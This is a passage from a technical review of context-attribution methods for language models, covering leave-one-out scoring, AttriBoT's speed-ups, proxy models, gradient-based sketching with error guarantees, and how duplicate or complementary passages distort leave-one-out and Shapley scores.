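With Qwen as the target, attention weights did better than AttriBoT while using a similar amount of compute. Their mAP was about ten points higher with Qwen than with Llama, and AttriBoT was Pareto-optimal only when attention weights were excluded from the comparison. Liu and colleagues call the attention weights' performance surprisingly good but don't explain it further. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) likewise notes that simple attention-based scoring is effective for some models and very inaccurate for others. Users can't know in advance which kind of model they have, but with an open model they could find out by checking a few dozen answers against exact scores.

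### Proxies from another family, and closed models

The proxies in the main experiments came from the same model families as their targets. To see how much this matters, Liu and colleagues also used Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B as proxies for the large Llama model, and Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B as proxies for the large Qwen model. The shortcuts still worked, but accuracy fell "somewhat", by an amount the paper shows only in charts.

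This loss matters most for closed models, such as those available only through an online interface. Their developers rarely release a small model from the same family, so an outsider who wants to explain an answer has to use a proxy from another family. The Llama and Qwen results suggest that this can work, but all of those models are open, and their agreement may not extend to models whose training is secret.

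Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, tested closed models directly. They gave eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages from the BoolQ dataset, removed one sentence of the input at a time, and recorded how far the balance between the two answers shifted. They then compared the shifts for every pair of models using r², the square of the Pearson correlation. When an open model stood in for a closed one, the median r² was 0.40, and individual pairs ranged from 0.03 to 0.56.

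Squaring Liu and colleagues' correlations gives 0.88 for the 8-billion-parameter proxy and 0.77 for the smallest one, about twice that median. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because Chlenski and colleagues looked only at two possible answers and also removed sentences from the instructions. But restricting the analysis to sentences from the passage changed the agreement by less than 0.05, so the instructions don't explain the gap. Noise doesn't explain it either, since repeated runs of the same model agreed at 0.91 or better.

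Models from the same family did not always agree closely. Agreement was only 0.56 between the Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. The highest value, 0.83, was between two versions of Llama of the same size. The median across all pairs fell from 0.45 to 0.17 when single words were used as sources.

Agreement with the closed model's answers is a poor test of a proxy, because it can be higher or lower than agreement about the sentences behind those answers. On BoolQ, the models' median agreement was 0.72 for answers and 0.45 for sentences. Much of the agreement about answers reflects that most models get most questions right. When Chlenski and colleagues looked only at questions with the same correct answer that both models had answered correctly, the models agreed more about the sentences than about the answers.

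How well a proxy model works also depends on the question. With Qwen 2.5 14B as the proxy for GPT-4o, Chlenski and colleagues checked how often both models had the same most influential sentence. In the third of questions where a single sentence supported the answer most strongly, the models agreed 82% of the time, compared with 29% expected by chance and 63% for choosing the sentence by word overlap. For the other questions, they agreed 47% of the time. The pattern was similar for all six models that the researchers treated as closed. The proxy's confidence in its answer didn't help identify the questions on which the proxy could be trusted.

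An outsider can partly trust a proxy's list when one sentence scores far above the rest, but should treat a list with similar scores as little better than a guess. They can check further only if the closed model provides token probabilities. The GPT-5 and Claude families don't, so Chlenski and colleagues had to leave them out.

*Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) tests a harder case, in which the task is to find the earlier step that an agent's action was based on. An agent is a system in which a language model takes actions, such as cancelling a flight booking. The agents ran on GPT-4.1, and three small open models with 2 or 3 billion parameters served as proxies, computing LOO scores for the agents' actions. Over 1,041 questions, the source step given by human-checked annotations had the highest score in 32% to 45% of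 cases, depending on the proxy, and was among the top five in 56% to 68%.

Those rates somewhat understate the proxies' accuracy. Each question concerned one aspect of an action, such as where a reservation number came from, while plain LOO scores cover the whole action. The annotations also record which step provided the information, which may not be the step that most affected GPT-4.1. Even so, an auditor who read only the top result would look at the wrong step more than half the time.

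### What a high correlation can hide

The correlations of 0.94 and 0.88 in the AttriBoT experiments are easy to overrate, because a few values that are much larger than the rest largely determine a Pearson correlation.

In the invented context of 40 sentences, the target model's scores were 4.1, 2.3, and 38 values of 0.1 or −0.1. Suppose a proxy scores the first two sentences 3.5 and 2.0, and gives each of the others 0.1 or −0.1 with no relation to the target's scores. The correlation is still 0.98, even though the two models agree reliably only on the first two sentences.

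This is harmless for Liu and colleagues, who wanted to find the two large scores, but it matters to anyone who reads further down the list. A source in sixth place may rank there because of noise in the proxy, and a correlation of 0.94 is almost no evidence that its rank is correct. The correlation of 0.97 between paragraphs and their sentences has the same limitation, because a few influential paragraphs could produce it by themselves.

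Chlenski and colleagues found that even two runs of GPT-4o on the same inputs ranked items differently. The scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.95, but the rankings had a correlation of only 0.87, because the order of the many scores near zero changed from run to run. No proxy could therefore eliminate all the disagreement in the lower part of a list.

The 85% recall is more informative than the correlations, since it counts only the sources that matter. It is also the less flattering figure.

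### Longer contexts and newer models

Liu and colleagues conclude that AttriBoT works across different context lengths, but the average lengths in their datasets differ by a factor of little more than three, and the longest average is about 4,100 tokens. RAG systems can supply many times as much text. Based on the formulas, the speed-ups should hold for these longer contexts, but accuracy is an open question. Ten sentences are a quarter of a HotpotQA context but only 2.5% of a 400-sentence context, where far more sentences could displace an influential one from the top ten. Testing this would require the exact scores that the shortcuts are meant to avoid computing, though doing so for a small sample of long contexts would be feasible.

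The tests also covered only question answering. The answer to a factual question is often a name or short phrase that depends on one or two sentences, whereas a summary draws on many parts of a text, so its LOO scores may have no clear outliers. Liu and colleagues expect question answering to be a reliable guide to other tasks because so many can be rephrased as questions, but they didn't test this.

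The nearest thing to an independent test on newer models is in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*. Its experiments ran AttriBoT and ContextCite on Llama 3 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, with news summaries as well as questions. One measure was the drop in the response's log-probability after removal of the source that each method ranked first:

| Target model | HotpotQA, ContextCite | HotpotQA, AttriBoT | News summaries, ContextCite | News summaries, AttriBoT |
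|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 41.7 | 23.3 | 52.8 | 52.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.2 | 92.2 | 51.9 | 104.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.5 | 27.0 | 55.9 | 64.0 |

Exact leave-one-out always gets the highest possible score on this measure, and a good approximation should come close to it. AttriBoT scored at least as high as ContextCite on both Qwen models, and about twice as high on the smaller one. The result for Llama on HotpotQA is hard to reconcile with the original experiments. ContextCite averaged 41.7, so exact leave-one-out would have scored at least that, and AttriBoT scored little more than half of it. The gap for Llama is similar on a third dataset, TyDiQA, where AttriBoT scored 38.9 and ContextCite scored 64.2.

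Either the shortcuts often missed the most influential sentence in that setting, or the two methods ran on different responses or divided the text differently. The table doesn't show which. The paper doesn't report speed-ups or mAP against exact LOO scores, so it doesn't test the main claims about AttriBoT. It does show that AttriBoT's accuracy can vary a great deal between models, so it is worth checking a sample of exact scores before relying on a new combination of model and settings.

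No comparable test seems to exist for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. These models raise a problem that didn't arise in the 2024 experiments, because LOO scoring keeps the text of the response fixed, including the reasoning. If the model has copied "opened in 1932" from the town history into its reasoning, the answer "1932" remains likely after the town history is removed, because the date is still in the reasoning. Scoring only the answer would make the town history look unimportant. Scoring the reasoning as well would capture the copying, but it makes the response much longer, and the formulas for the amount of computation assume that the response is short compared with the context.

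## Can all the scores be estimated with a guaranteed error?

Users of the AttriBoT shortcuts can't tell how wrong a score is without computing the exact one. Liaw and colleagues propose a method that limits the error of every score at once, provided the model meets a condition called stability. The number of model runs it needs doesn't grow with the number of sources. The method treats removing a source as the end of a gradual change and uses calculus to predict the result.

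### Fading a source out

Continuous masking gives each source a weight w between 0 and 1, where 0 keeps the source and 1 removes it. Each layer of the model runs several attention calculations, called heads, in parallel. Every head in every layer multiplies each source's share of attention by 1 − w, then rescales all the shares so that they add up to 100% again.

In the invented question about the Alder Bridge, one head might give 90% of its attention to the biography just before the model writes "Lindqvist", and the other 10% to the rest of the input. A weight of 0.5 would cut the biography's 90 to 45, so after rescaling its share would be 45 out of 55, or 82%.

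| Weight on the biography | Biography's share of the head's attention |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 82% |
| 0.9 | 47% |
| 1 | 0% |

At a weight of 1, no token can draw on the source in any layer. The result is the same as running the model without the source, except that all other tokens keep their original positions. Deleting the text, as Liu and colleagues do, shifts everything after it to earlier positions. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) masks tokens to avoid this shift, and because the text may have to be split into tokens again after a deletion. Masking and deletion can give somewhat different scores, and the guarantee applies only to masking.

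*AtMan* (2023) used graded masking before this method did. It weakened the attention to one input token at a time and measured the effect on the output, which still takes a run for every token. Liaw and colleagues use weights because they make the log-probability of the response a smooth function L(w), where w is the list of all the weights. The LOO score of a source is L with all weights at zero minus L with only that source's weight at one.

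### One gradient for every score

The gradient of L is a list of slopes, one per source. Each slope is the rate at which the log-probability begins to change as that source's weight rises from zero. Backpropagation, the algorithm used to train neural networks, computes all the slopes together for the price of a few forward passes. Extending each slope in a straight line to a weight of one gives the first-order estimate:

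**LOO score of source i ≈ −(slope of L in the weight of source i, with all weights at zero)**

For 40 sources, one gradient replaces 40 forward passes. The estimate is exact if the log-probability changes linearly with the weight, but the table shows that attention doesn't. At a weight of zero, the biography's share falls by 9 percentage points per unit of weight, so the linear estimate predicts a loss of 9 points, while the actual loss is 90. If a source has a share s of a head's attention, the slope predicts only a fraction 1 − s of the loss. The estimate is therefore worst for a source that dominates a head, which is often the source a user is looking for. The ranking may still be correct, since a score depends on many heads.

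*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls this problem saturation and gives an example in which an input changes the output by 0.993 while the local slope is only 0.034. The usual remedy is to average the slope over the whole path from present to absent. Each source has its own path, so this would take several gradients per source, which is more work than removing the source.

The slope can also be exactly zero. Liaw and colleagues use the function

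**f(w) = wᵀAw**

where A is a symmetric table with one number for every pair of sources. Written out, the function adds up Aᵢⱼwᵢwⱼ over all pairs. Its gradient is 2Aw, which is zero when all weights are zero, so the first-order estimate gives every source a score of zero. Yet removing source i alone changes the output by Aᵢᵢ. If that number were −2.3, the true LOO score would be 2.3. The function comes from a proof and doesn't describe a real model, but it rules out any general guarantee based on a single gradient.

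Interpretability researchers have met the same difficulty with attribution patching, which uses a gradient to predict the effect of replacing one of a model's internal values. *AtP* (2024) found that this missed many important values that feed into saturated attention, and reduced the misses by recomputing the attention step exactly. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) traces most of the error to how the rest of the network responds, which correcting one step can't fix. It adds a second-order term to account for curvature, which improved the estimates in models with up to 9 billion parameters. However, its tests changed single tokens, and removing a passage is a much larger change.

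The gradient baseline in the AttriBoT tests measured sensitivity to the numbers that represent each token, so its results don't show how accurate masking slopes would be.

### Later terms and the stability condition

A Taylor expansion extends the straight line with terms for curvature, for the change in curvature, and so on:

**L with source i removed = L with all sources + first-degree term + second-degree term + third-degree term + …**

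The first-degree term is the slope. For f(w) = wᵀAw, the second-degree term is Aᵢᵢ and all higher-degree terms are zero, so the first two terms give the exact answer.

Attention can require many more terms. For the head with 90% of its attention on the biography, the first four terms are losses of 9, 8.1, 7.3 and 6.6 points, each nine-tenths of the one before. Together, they account for 31 of the 90 points. If the biography had only 25% of the head's attention, each term would be a quarter of the one before, and the first four would account for 24.9 of the 25 points.

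A guarantee needs a limit on the terms that the program leaves out. The stability condition supplies one. It covers the interactions between sources as well as the terms for single sources, so with 40 sources there are 1,600 numbers at degree two and 64,000 at degree three. The size of a degree is the square root of the sum of the squares of all its numbers. A function is stable if

**size of degree r ≤ α(B) / Bʳ**

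for every positive number B and every degree r from one upwards. Here α(B) is a limit that depends on B but not on r. The proof uses only B = 4, for which the limit on each degree is a quarter of the limit on the one before. If the program stops after four degrees, what it leaves out is at most α(4) / 768.

The attention head in the example keeps to this pace only if the biography receives at most a quarter of the head's attention. This is a reason to doubt that a whole model is stable when one passage contains the answer and several heads concentrate on it, though it doesn't settle the question. The proof also replaces steps such as attention with polynomials. A polynomial's expansion has finitely many terms, so α(4) is always finite, and the practical question is how large it is.

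The stability condition comes from Gunn (2026), *How to sketch a learning algorithm*, which gives a method for predicting how a model would behave if certain training examples had been left out. Gunn points out that stability is stronger than continuity, because it limits the combined size of the effects in all directions and not just the effect in any single direction. At degree two, the combined size can be up to the square root of the number of sources times the largest single effect, or 20 times for 400 sources.

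### Estimating the terms from random directions

Computing the higher terms one source at a time would again take at least one run per source. Sketching estimates them for all sources together by changing all the weights at once in a random direction.

For example, suppose the table A of second-degree terms has −0.8 for the biography, −0.5 for the town history and 0.3 for their interaction. The program needs the first two numbers, but each run gives only the product of A and a direction the program has chosen. With the direction (1, 1), the product is (−0.5, −0.2). With (1, −1), it is (−1.1, 0.8), and multiplying each entry by the matching entry of the direction gives (−1.1, −0.8). Averaging this with the first product gives the two numbers needed, (−0.8, −0.5), because the interaction of 0.3 is added in one and subtracted in the other.

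When there are more sources and the directions are random, the interactions don't cancel completely. *Stochastic diagonal estimation* (2022) writes each estimate as the true number plus a remainder, made up of interactions, that shrinks as the program averages over more directions.

The full method of Liaw and colleagues has five steps:

1. Draw a random direction, which assigns a random complex number to each source.
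2. Compute the gradient along this direction, using polynomials in place of ordinary numbers throughout the model. The coefficients of the result contain the information about every degree up to a chosen maximum, so one run covers them all.
3. For each source and degree, combine the result with the source's own random number to get an estimate that is correct on average. Repeat with new directions, discard the few highest and lowest estimates, and average the rest. This trimmed average keeps rare extreme values from spoiling the result.
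4. Use the same runs to estimate how uncertain each source's total is. Remove the most uncertain sources one at a time and compute their scores exactly.
5. For every other source, add the averaged terms to the exact first-degree term.

The random numbers must be complex from degree three onwards, because some unwanted interactions are then multiplied by their squares. The square of a real number is never negative, so these interactions would always shift the estimate in the same direction. With random complex numbers, the squares can point in any direction in the plane and average to zero. A complex weight doesn't correspond to any degree of removal, but the attention formulas still produce a value.

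Gunn's original sketch records how the output changes along each direction, which gives one number per degree. Liaw and colleagues record how the gradient changes, which gives one number per source for each degree and makes the estimates less noisy. This takes only a constant factor more computation.

### What the guarantee costs

Let ε be the accuracy setting. With a probability of 99%, every score has an error of at most a constant times ε, as long as α(4) stays below a fixed limit. The number of evaluation calls is on the order of

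**√(log(1/ε)) / ε**

The number of sources doesn't appear in this expression. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the number of calls by about 14. A direct adaptation of Gunn's method would need on the order of log(n) / ε² calls for n sources, so the same reduction in ε would multiply the number of calls by about 100.

The saving comes from the fourth step. *A Tight Analysis of Hutchinson's Diagonal Estimator* (2022) shows that the standard random estimator for a table's diagonal entries Aᵢᵢ needs on the order of 1 / ε² products to limit the total error over all of them. Liaw and colleagues limit the largest single error instead. Stability caps the combined uncertainty of all the sources, so only a few can be very uncertain, and the program scores those exactly.

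The more precise form of the theorem sets the maximum error at ε × α(4), so the guarantee's usefulness depends on α(4), which users don't know. With ε at 1/16 and α(4) at 1, no score would be off by more than about 0.06. With α(4) at 50, the limit would be about 3, larger than the town history's score of 2.3. Also, the number of calls is independent of the number of sources only if α(4) doesn't grow with the length of the context.

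The constants left out by "on the order of" are large. With ε at 1/16 and a 99% chance of success, the settings in the proof require about 19,100 random directions and 360 exact removals. Computing every score exactly would take fewer calls for any context with fewer than about 19,500 sources. Constants in such proofs are often much larger than practice requires, so the real break-even point could be far lower. A context would reach it most easily when each token counts as a source, which is how Liaw and colleagues first state the problem.

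A call with a random direction also takes more computation than a forward pass because it includes backpropagation, handles a polynomial at every step and uses complex arithmetic. Its memory use grows in proportion to the number of degrees.

Liaw and colleagues also prove that no method that learns about the model only through such calls can guarantee the same accuracy for all stable functions with substantially fewer of them. Their proof adapts an argument from *Fixed-sparsity matrix approximation from matrix-vector products* (2024). It again uses f(w) = wᵀAw, this time filling the table A with random numbers. Each call reveals only a couple of products of A with chosen directions. After too few calls, at least half of the diagonal numbers remain partly random, whatever directions the method chose, so even the best guesses are likely to include at least one that is wrong by more than the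 permitted error.

This bound applies to the worst case. A language model is more regular than a random table, and a method that exploits this could need fewer calls, for example by using the fact that most answers depend on only a few sources. The bound also doesn't cover methods that use the model's internal results, as key-value caching does.

### A test with twelve passages

Liaw and colleagues tested the method on one prompt, using the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters. The prompt contained twelve short, invented news items and asked what colour a certain coating turns when heated. Only the seventh item contained the answer, blue.

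The program first used the simple gradient to rank the items by the size of their slopes. The seventh item ranked first, and its exact score confirmed that removing it lowered the log-probability more than removing any other item. The program kept this item in the prompt and applied the sketches to the other eleven. In each of 128 trials, it used eight random directions, dropped the highest and lowest of the eight estimates, and averaged the other six.

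With the same number of directions, the new sketches varied less between trials than sketches of Gunn's kind. In the cases shown, the program's uncertainty estimate stayed above the actual spread and rose with it. The method relies on this estimate to choose which sources to score exactly.

The evidence for stability is weaker. The estimated size of the terms fell with each degree, but Liaw and colleagues checked only four degrees, after setting aside the seventh item. The remaining items were irrelevant to the question, so the test left out the kind of source most likely to dominate attention. Setting such a source aside may be a good remedy, since the condition then has to hold only for the rest. But in a real RAG system, several retrieved passages may be relevant, and the program would have to find them all before it could set them aside.

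Gunn's experiments covered far more degrees. In microgpt, a very small language model trained on a list of names, the estimated sizes of the terms fell rapidly over 100 degrees. However, those terms describe the removal of training examples, and Gunn left open how they change with model size and the amount of data.

Liaw and colleagues call their experiments "extremely minimal" and a proof of concept, and they note that scoring all twelve items exactly may be faster. They compared their method with Gunn's kind of sketch but not with AttriBoT. They ran the model with 64-bit numbers, which take four times the memory of the commonly used 16-bit numbers.

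Nobody has yet shown that large models are stable on real retrieved passages, or found the number of sources at which sketching becomes faster than exact scoring. Stability can be partly measured, because random directions also yield estimates of the size of each degree. A user could check whether these sizes fall quickly on a particular input, but only for the degrees the program computes, and the guarantee also depends on later degrees.

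## What happens when passages repeat one another or only work together?

Liaw and colleagues' guarantee limits the gap between an estimate and the exact LOO score. But even the exact score can mislead when passages overlap or depend on one another. A passage that states the answer can score close to zero because another passage also states it, and two passages that are useful only together can each get credit for the whole answer.

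### Two cases with two passages

Suppose someone asks when the Alder Bridge opened, and the retriever returns a town history and a newspaper article that both say 1932. These passages are duplicates, because the model can answer from either one.

Now suppose a user asks when the bridge designed by Lindqvist opened. One passage says that Lindqvist designed the Alder Bridge, and the other says that the Alder Bridge opened in 1932. These passages are complements, because the model needs both to answer. The figures below are invented.

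| | Duplicates | Complements |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of "1932" with both passages | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| With only one passage | −0.15 | −4.0 |
| With neither passage | −4.0 | −4.0 |
| Effect of removing both | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| LOO score of each passage | 0.05 | 3.9 |
| Sum of the LOO scores | 0.1 | 7.8 |

In both cases, the passages together raise the probability of the answer from about 2% to 90%. The duplicates have LOO scores of only 0.05 because when one is missing, the other still gives the date. The complements each score 3.9, so their scores add up to twice their total effect.

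Terms vary between papers. *Source Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Nematov, Kalai and colleagues, 2025) uses "synergy" for passages that are useful only together and "complementarity" for passages that answer separate parts of a question, as the biography and the town history did in the original bridge example. LOO scores have few problems with complementary passages, because each passage mainly affects its own part of the response.

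### The Shapley value

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a group's earnings among its members. To apply it to passages, start with an empty context and add the passages one at a time. Each passage changes the log-probability of the response by some amount when it is added. The Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders:

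**Shapley value of source i = average over all orders of [ log p(R | Q, earlier sources and i) − log p(R | Q, earlier sources) ]**

The LOO score is the change in those orders where source i comes last.

Two passages have only two possible orders. For the duplicates, the town history adds 3.85 if it comes first and 0.05 if it comes second, an average of 1.95. A complement adds nothing if it comes first and 3.9 if it comes second, so its average is also 1.95.

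Patel, Zhou and Fanti (2025), in *MaxShapley*, list four properties that together define the Shapley value:

- The scores add up to the total effect of all the sources.
- Two sources that make the same difference to every set of other sources have equal scores.
- A source that never makes a difference scores zero.
- If the value of a set is the sum of two measures, each source's score is the sum of its scores on those measures.

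LOO scores have all of these properties except the first. In the example, they add up to 0.1 for the duplicates and 7.8 for the complements, while the Shapley values add up to 3.9 in both cases.

The Shapley value therefore finds the duplicates that LOO misses. However, every passage in the example scores 1.95, so a reader can't tell whether the answer needs both passages or only one. This matters if one passage is unreliable. The other would still be a good source for the date if the two are duplicates, but it couldn't support the answer alone if they are complements.

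One more forward pass, with both passages removed, distinguishes the two cases by giving a leave-two-out score, here 3.9. If the passages' individual LOO scores add up to far less than 3.9, they are duplicates, and if the sum is far more, they are complements. This test works well for a pair that someone already suspects, but 40 sources form 780 pairs, and checking them all would take about 20 times as many passes as LOO. The test also fails if a third passage repeats the same fact, because removing any two copies leaves one in place.

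Exact Shapley values are much slower to compute than leave-one-out scores because they require the log-probability of the response for every possible subset of the sources. Ten sources have 1,024 subsets, and 40 have more than a trillion. Practical methods therefore estimate the values from a sample of subsets, or of orders in which the sources are added.

Repetition can also lower the rank of passages that state a fact when they are ranked by Shapley value. If ten passages give the date and any one of them is enough, they share the 3.9 and score about 0.39 each. A passage with an unrelated effect of 0.5 would then rank above all ten.

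### Duplicates in the shortcuts

The shortcuts approximate LOO scores, so they have the same problem with duplicates, and some add new problems. Key-value caching reproduces the score of 0.05, and a proxy model is likely to give a similar one. The result of hierarchical attribution depends on how the program groups the sources.

Suppose the town history and the newspaper article are in different groups, and nothing else in either group affects the answer. Removing one group leaves the date in the other, so each group scores 0.05. If the program keeps two groups and two others score 0.1, it discards both copies of the date. It then computes the final scores in a shortened context, where the answer's log-probability is about −4.0. Comparing the answer's log-probability in the full and shortened contexts would reveal the loss, because the two values differ by 3.9.

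If both copies are in the same group, that group scores 3.9 and the program keeps it. In the second round, each copy scores 0.05, so no passage in the high-scoring group appears important. Liu and colleagues found that paragraph scores in HotpotQA closely matched the summed scores of their sentences, which suggests that repetition within a paragraph had little effect there. But they compared each paragraph only with its own sentences, so the result doesn't rule out copies in different paragraphs.

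Sometimes the first round keeps only one copy. For example, the program might keep the article's group because of another sentence in it and discard the town history's group. The article is then the only source of the date, and its score rises from 0.05 to 3.85. The user sees a high score for the article and no score for the town history, although the two had equal effects in the original context. Proxy pruning can produce the same result, and a tiny difference between the proxy's scores may determine which copy it keeps.

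AttriBoT's accuracy tests wouldn't reveal these errors. Liu and colleagues counted a source as important only if its exact leave-one-out score was unusually high. A duplicated sentence scores near zero, so missing it doesn't lower an approximation's measured accuracy.

### How often facts appear more than once

Retrievers choose passages for their relevance to one question, so they often return several that state the same fact. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured this repetition in *One Fact, Many Places*, using two datasets of questions about long documents with charts and tables. Both datasets list the evidence for each answer, and the researchers looked for strict copies, which state the same fact with the same value elsewhere.

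In MMLongBench-Doc, 19.5% of the test questions had a strict copy elsewhere in the document. In MMDocRAG, each question comes with 15 retrieved candidates, and for 28.1% of the questions a candidate outside the listed evidence supplied a required fact by itself. Counting repeats within the listed evidence as well, 52% of the questions had a fact with at least two supporting candidates. The 52% figure is the most relevant for LOO because a second copy lowers the score whether or not the dataset lists it as evidence.

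Repetition varies widely by document type. In MMLongBench-Doc, the evidence for 14 of 26 questions about financial reports had a copy elsewhere in the document, since these reports give the same figures in several statements. The same was true for only one of 24 questions about tutorial slides.

The language model Claude labelled the copies, and two people independently checked 60 questions. They confirmed nearly all the copies Claude had labelled, but in each dataset they also found copies in two of the 15 questions that Claude had marked as having none. Correcting for this would raise the rates to roughly a third in both datasets, though 15 questions are too few for a precise correction. The rates may differ in text-only collections, because many of the copies were sentences that restated a chart. A collection of news reports could easily contain more repetition.

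To find out how copies affect removal tests, Yuan and colleagues gave four models six pages that included both the listed evidence and a copy. For each question a model answered correctly, they masked the listed evidence and asked again. Then they masked every known copy as well.

| Model | Correct answers tested | Still correct without the listed evidence | Still correct without any known copy | Correct without the listed evidence, wrong without any known copy |
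|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86% | 31% | 55% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 77% | 31% | 46% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 94% | 53% | 41% |
| Qwen3-4B, text only | 25 | 76% | 20% | 56% |

For 41% to 56% of the answers, masking the listed evidence made it look unimportant, even though the answer depended on a fact in that evidence. In one case, a survey figure of 92% appeared in a chart and a sentence on both page 7 and page 34. Masking random text covering the same area changed only 4% to 10% of the answers.

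These samples are small, and Yuan and colleagues chose the questions because they had copies, so the percentages don't apply to questions in general. The masks also failed a validity check for InternVL3 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Masking a fact with no known copy should have prevented a correct answer, but more than the permitted 20% of correct answers survived. In most of these cases, the fact was still visible elsewhere in the pages. Such missed copies would make the effect in the table look smaller than it is.

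The experiment measured only whether answers stayed correct, so it missed any loss of confidence that an LOO score would detect. With good duplicates, though, that loss may be as small as the 0.05 in the bridge example.

Yuan and colleagues also tested ContextCite, which relies on random removals. When the input contained a copy of the listed evidence, that evidence had an average rank of 13.0, compared with 2.7 for facts without a known copy. It received about a third of the usual score, but all the copies together received about as much as the evidence for an unrepeated fact, so ContextCite divided the credit among them, much as the Shapley value does. The rankings changed considerably between 64 and 128 random removals, so only the averages are informative. LOO wasn't part of this test, but most of the credit disappears when it is applied to the bridge example, where the two copies get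 a combined score of 0.1 out of 3.9.

Test sets can hide the problem if their makers also found the evidence by removing one item at a time. DocAttriBench masked one element of a page at a time and filtered out ambiguous cases. Yuan and colleagues found that the benchmark kept 68% of the questions without copies and 37% of those with copies. They didn't have the filtering records, so they couldn't show that the copies caused the difference.

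### Three different questions

Yuan and colleagues separate three questions that are easy to confuse:

1. Is this region necessary, meaning that the answer changes when it alone is removed?
2. Does the answer depend on this fact, meaning that it changes when every copy is removed?
3. Which copy did the model read?

LOO addresses only the first question, and its results in the bridge example are correct. Either duplicate is unnecessary when the other is present, so a score of 0.05 is right. Someone shortening the context could delete the town history and lose almost nothing. Both complements are necessary, so their scores of 3.9 are also right, and the only mistake would be to add them.

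A low score doesn't show that the model ignored the passage or that the answer came from parametric memory. The relative rule in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* can lead to the second error. If the two duplicates score 0.05 each and a third passage scores 0.4, their shares are 10%, 10% and 80%. Both duplicates fall below an equal share of 33%, so the rule attributes their content mainly to parametric memory, even though the answer would have a probability of only 2% without them.

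A low score also justifies removing a passage only if the others stay. Either duplicate can be deleted safely while the other remains, but a program that deleted every passage with a score below 0.1 would delete both.

Removing both copies together answers the second question, and the score of 3.9 shows that the model's answer depends on the date in the context. If the copies are interchangeable, no combination of removals can answer the third question. Yuan and colleagues point out that the model's answer may stay the same when either copy is removed, whichever one the model used.

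Differences in wording can hint at which of two near-duplicate documents a model used. Nematov and colleagues wrote questions about imaginary places, each with ten documents, two of them near-duplicates. In one example, the two described the traditional greeting in "Blimpton", one as "touching elbows" and the other as an "elbow-touch greeting". Mistral 7B used the phrasing of whichever document came first, and that document received the higher score.

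The first document's higher score may well be accurate, although Nematov and colleagues call it position bias. The response used that document's words, so removing it would make those words less likely even though the other document contains the same information. The score can therefore show where the wording came from. When the answer is something like "1932", which looks the same in both documents, the wording gives no clue to its source.

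### Grouping copies before scoring

One remedy is to remove duplicates before the model answers. The remaining copy would then score 3.85. If the model has already answered, a program can treat all the copies as a single source. Removing them together gives a score of 3.9 and takes fewer passes than scoring them separately. Yuan and colleagues call the equivalent procedure for documents "set-level masking".

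Finding the copies is the hard part. Software can easily detect identical passages, but paraphrases share few words with the original, and a sentence may restate a chart. Yuan and colleagues first tried flagging every page that contained the same key numbers or phrases. This found 88% of the pages with copies, but only 25% of the flagged pages contained one, because a number such as "41%" can refer to many things.

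They then used Qwen2.5-VL-7B to check whether each candidate stated the same fact. Precision rose to 50%, but the program now found only 47% of the pages with copies. After a reviewer identified ten real copies missing from the original labels, precision rose to 68% and the share of pages found rose to 55%.

Grouping passages by general similarity can also put passages that contradict each other in the same group. The brochure that dates the Alder Bridge to 1934 could closely resemble the town history that dates it to 1932. A program that grouped them would remove the support for the answer and the evidence against it together, and the two effects would partly cancel. A useful similarity check has to compare specific names and values as well as the topic.

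Grouping copies of the evidence helped even when the grouping was imperfect. When Yuan and colleagues masked only the listed evidence, three models kept between 76% and 86% of their correct answers. Masking the automatically detected copies as well reduced this to between 32% and 38%. Masking every text block with a labelled copy reduced it to between 20% and 24%, so automatic detection achieved nearly 80% of the reduction possible with labelled copies. Masking unrelated text of the same area had little effect.

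Masking every block with a matching number or phrase reduced survival further, but it hid three times as much text, and only 27% of the additional blocks contained a known copy. Removing too much text makes a fact look more important than it is, because its attribution score includes the effects of unrelated text.

### LOO and Shapley scores on retrieved documents

Nematov and colleagues compared LOO with exact Shapley values on 100 questions from each of two datasets, Natural Questions and BioASQ. Each question came with ten documents, of which five were relevant. For each k from 2 to 5, they searched every possible set of k documents for the one whose joint removal most reduced the log-probability of the response. Then they checked how many of those documents were among each method's top k. These are the results for Natural Questions:

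| Model | LOO, k = 2 | Shapley, k = 2 | LOO, k = 5 | Shapley, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| Llama 8B | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.78 |

Choosing documents at random would give 0.2 for k = 2 and 0.5 for k = 5. LOO is therefore much better than chance at finding the two documents whose removal does the most damage, but only a little better at finding the five. LOO scores each document by removing it alone, so its scores can poorly predict the effect of removing several together.

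Adding a third passage to the bridge example shows how both LOO and the Shapley value can fail to find the most damaging pair of passages to remove. Suppose removing the third passage lowers the log-probability by 1.0, whatever else is in the context. If the other two are duplicates, they are the most damaging pair. LOO ranks the third passage first and misses one of the duplicates, while the Shapley value finds both. If the other two are complements, removing one of them already lowers the log-probability by 3.9, so the most damaging pair is one complement and the third passage, which together lower it by 4.9. Both methods would instead choose the two complements. Cases like this may partly explain why the Shapley value also falls well short of 1.

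For ten documents, LOO takes 11 forward passes and exact Shapley values take 1,024. Approximations of the Shapley value can take far fewer. The best one, Kernel SHAP, scored between 0.67 and 0.75 with 32 subsets, about three times as many passes as LOO. Users who care only about the top document gain less from the extra passes, because all the methods, including LOO, agreed with exact Shapley values on that document in roughly 80% of cases.

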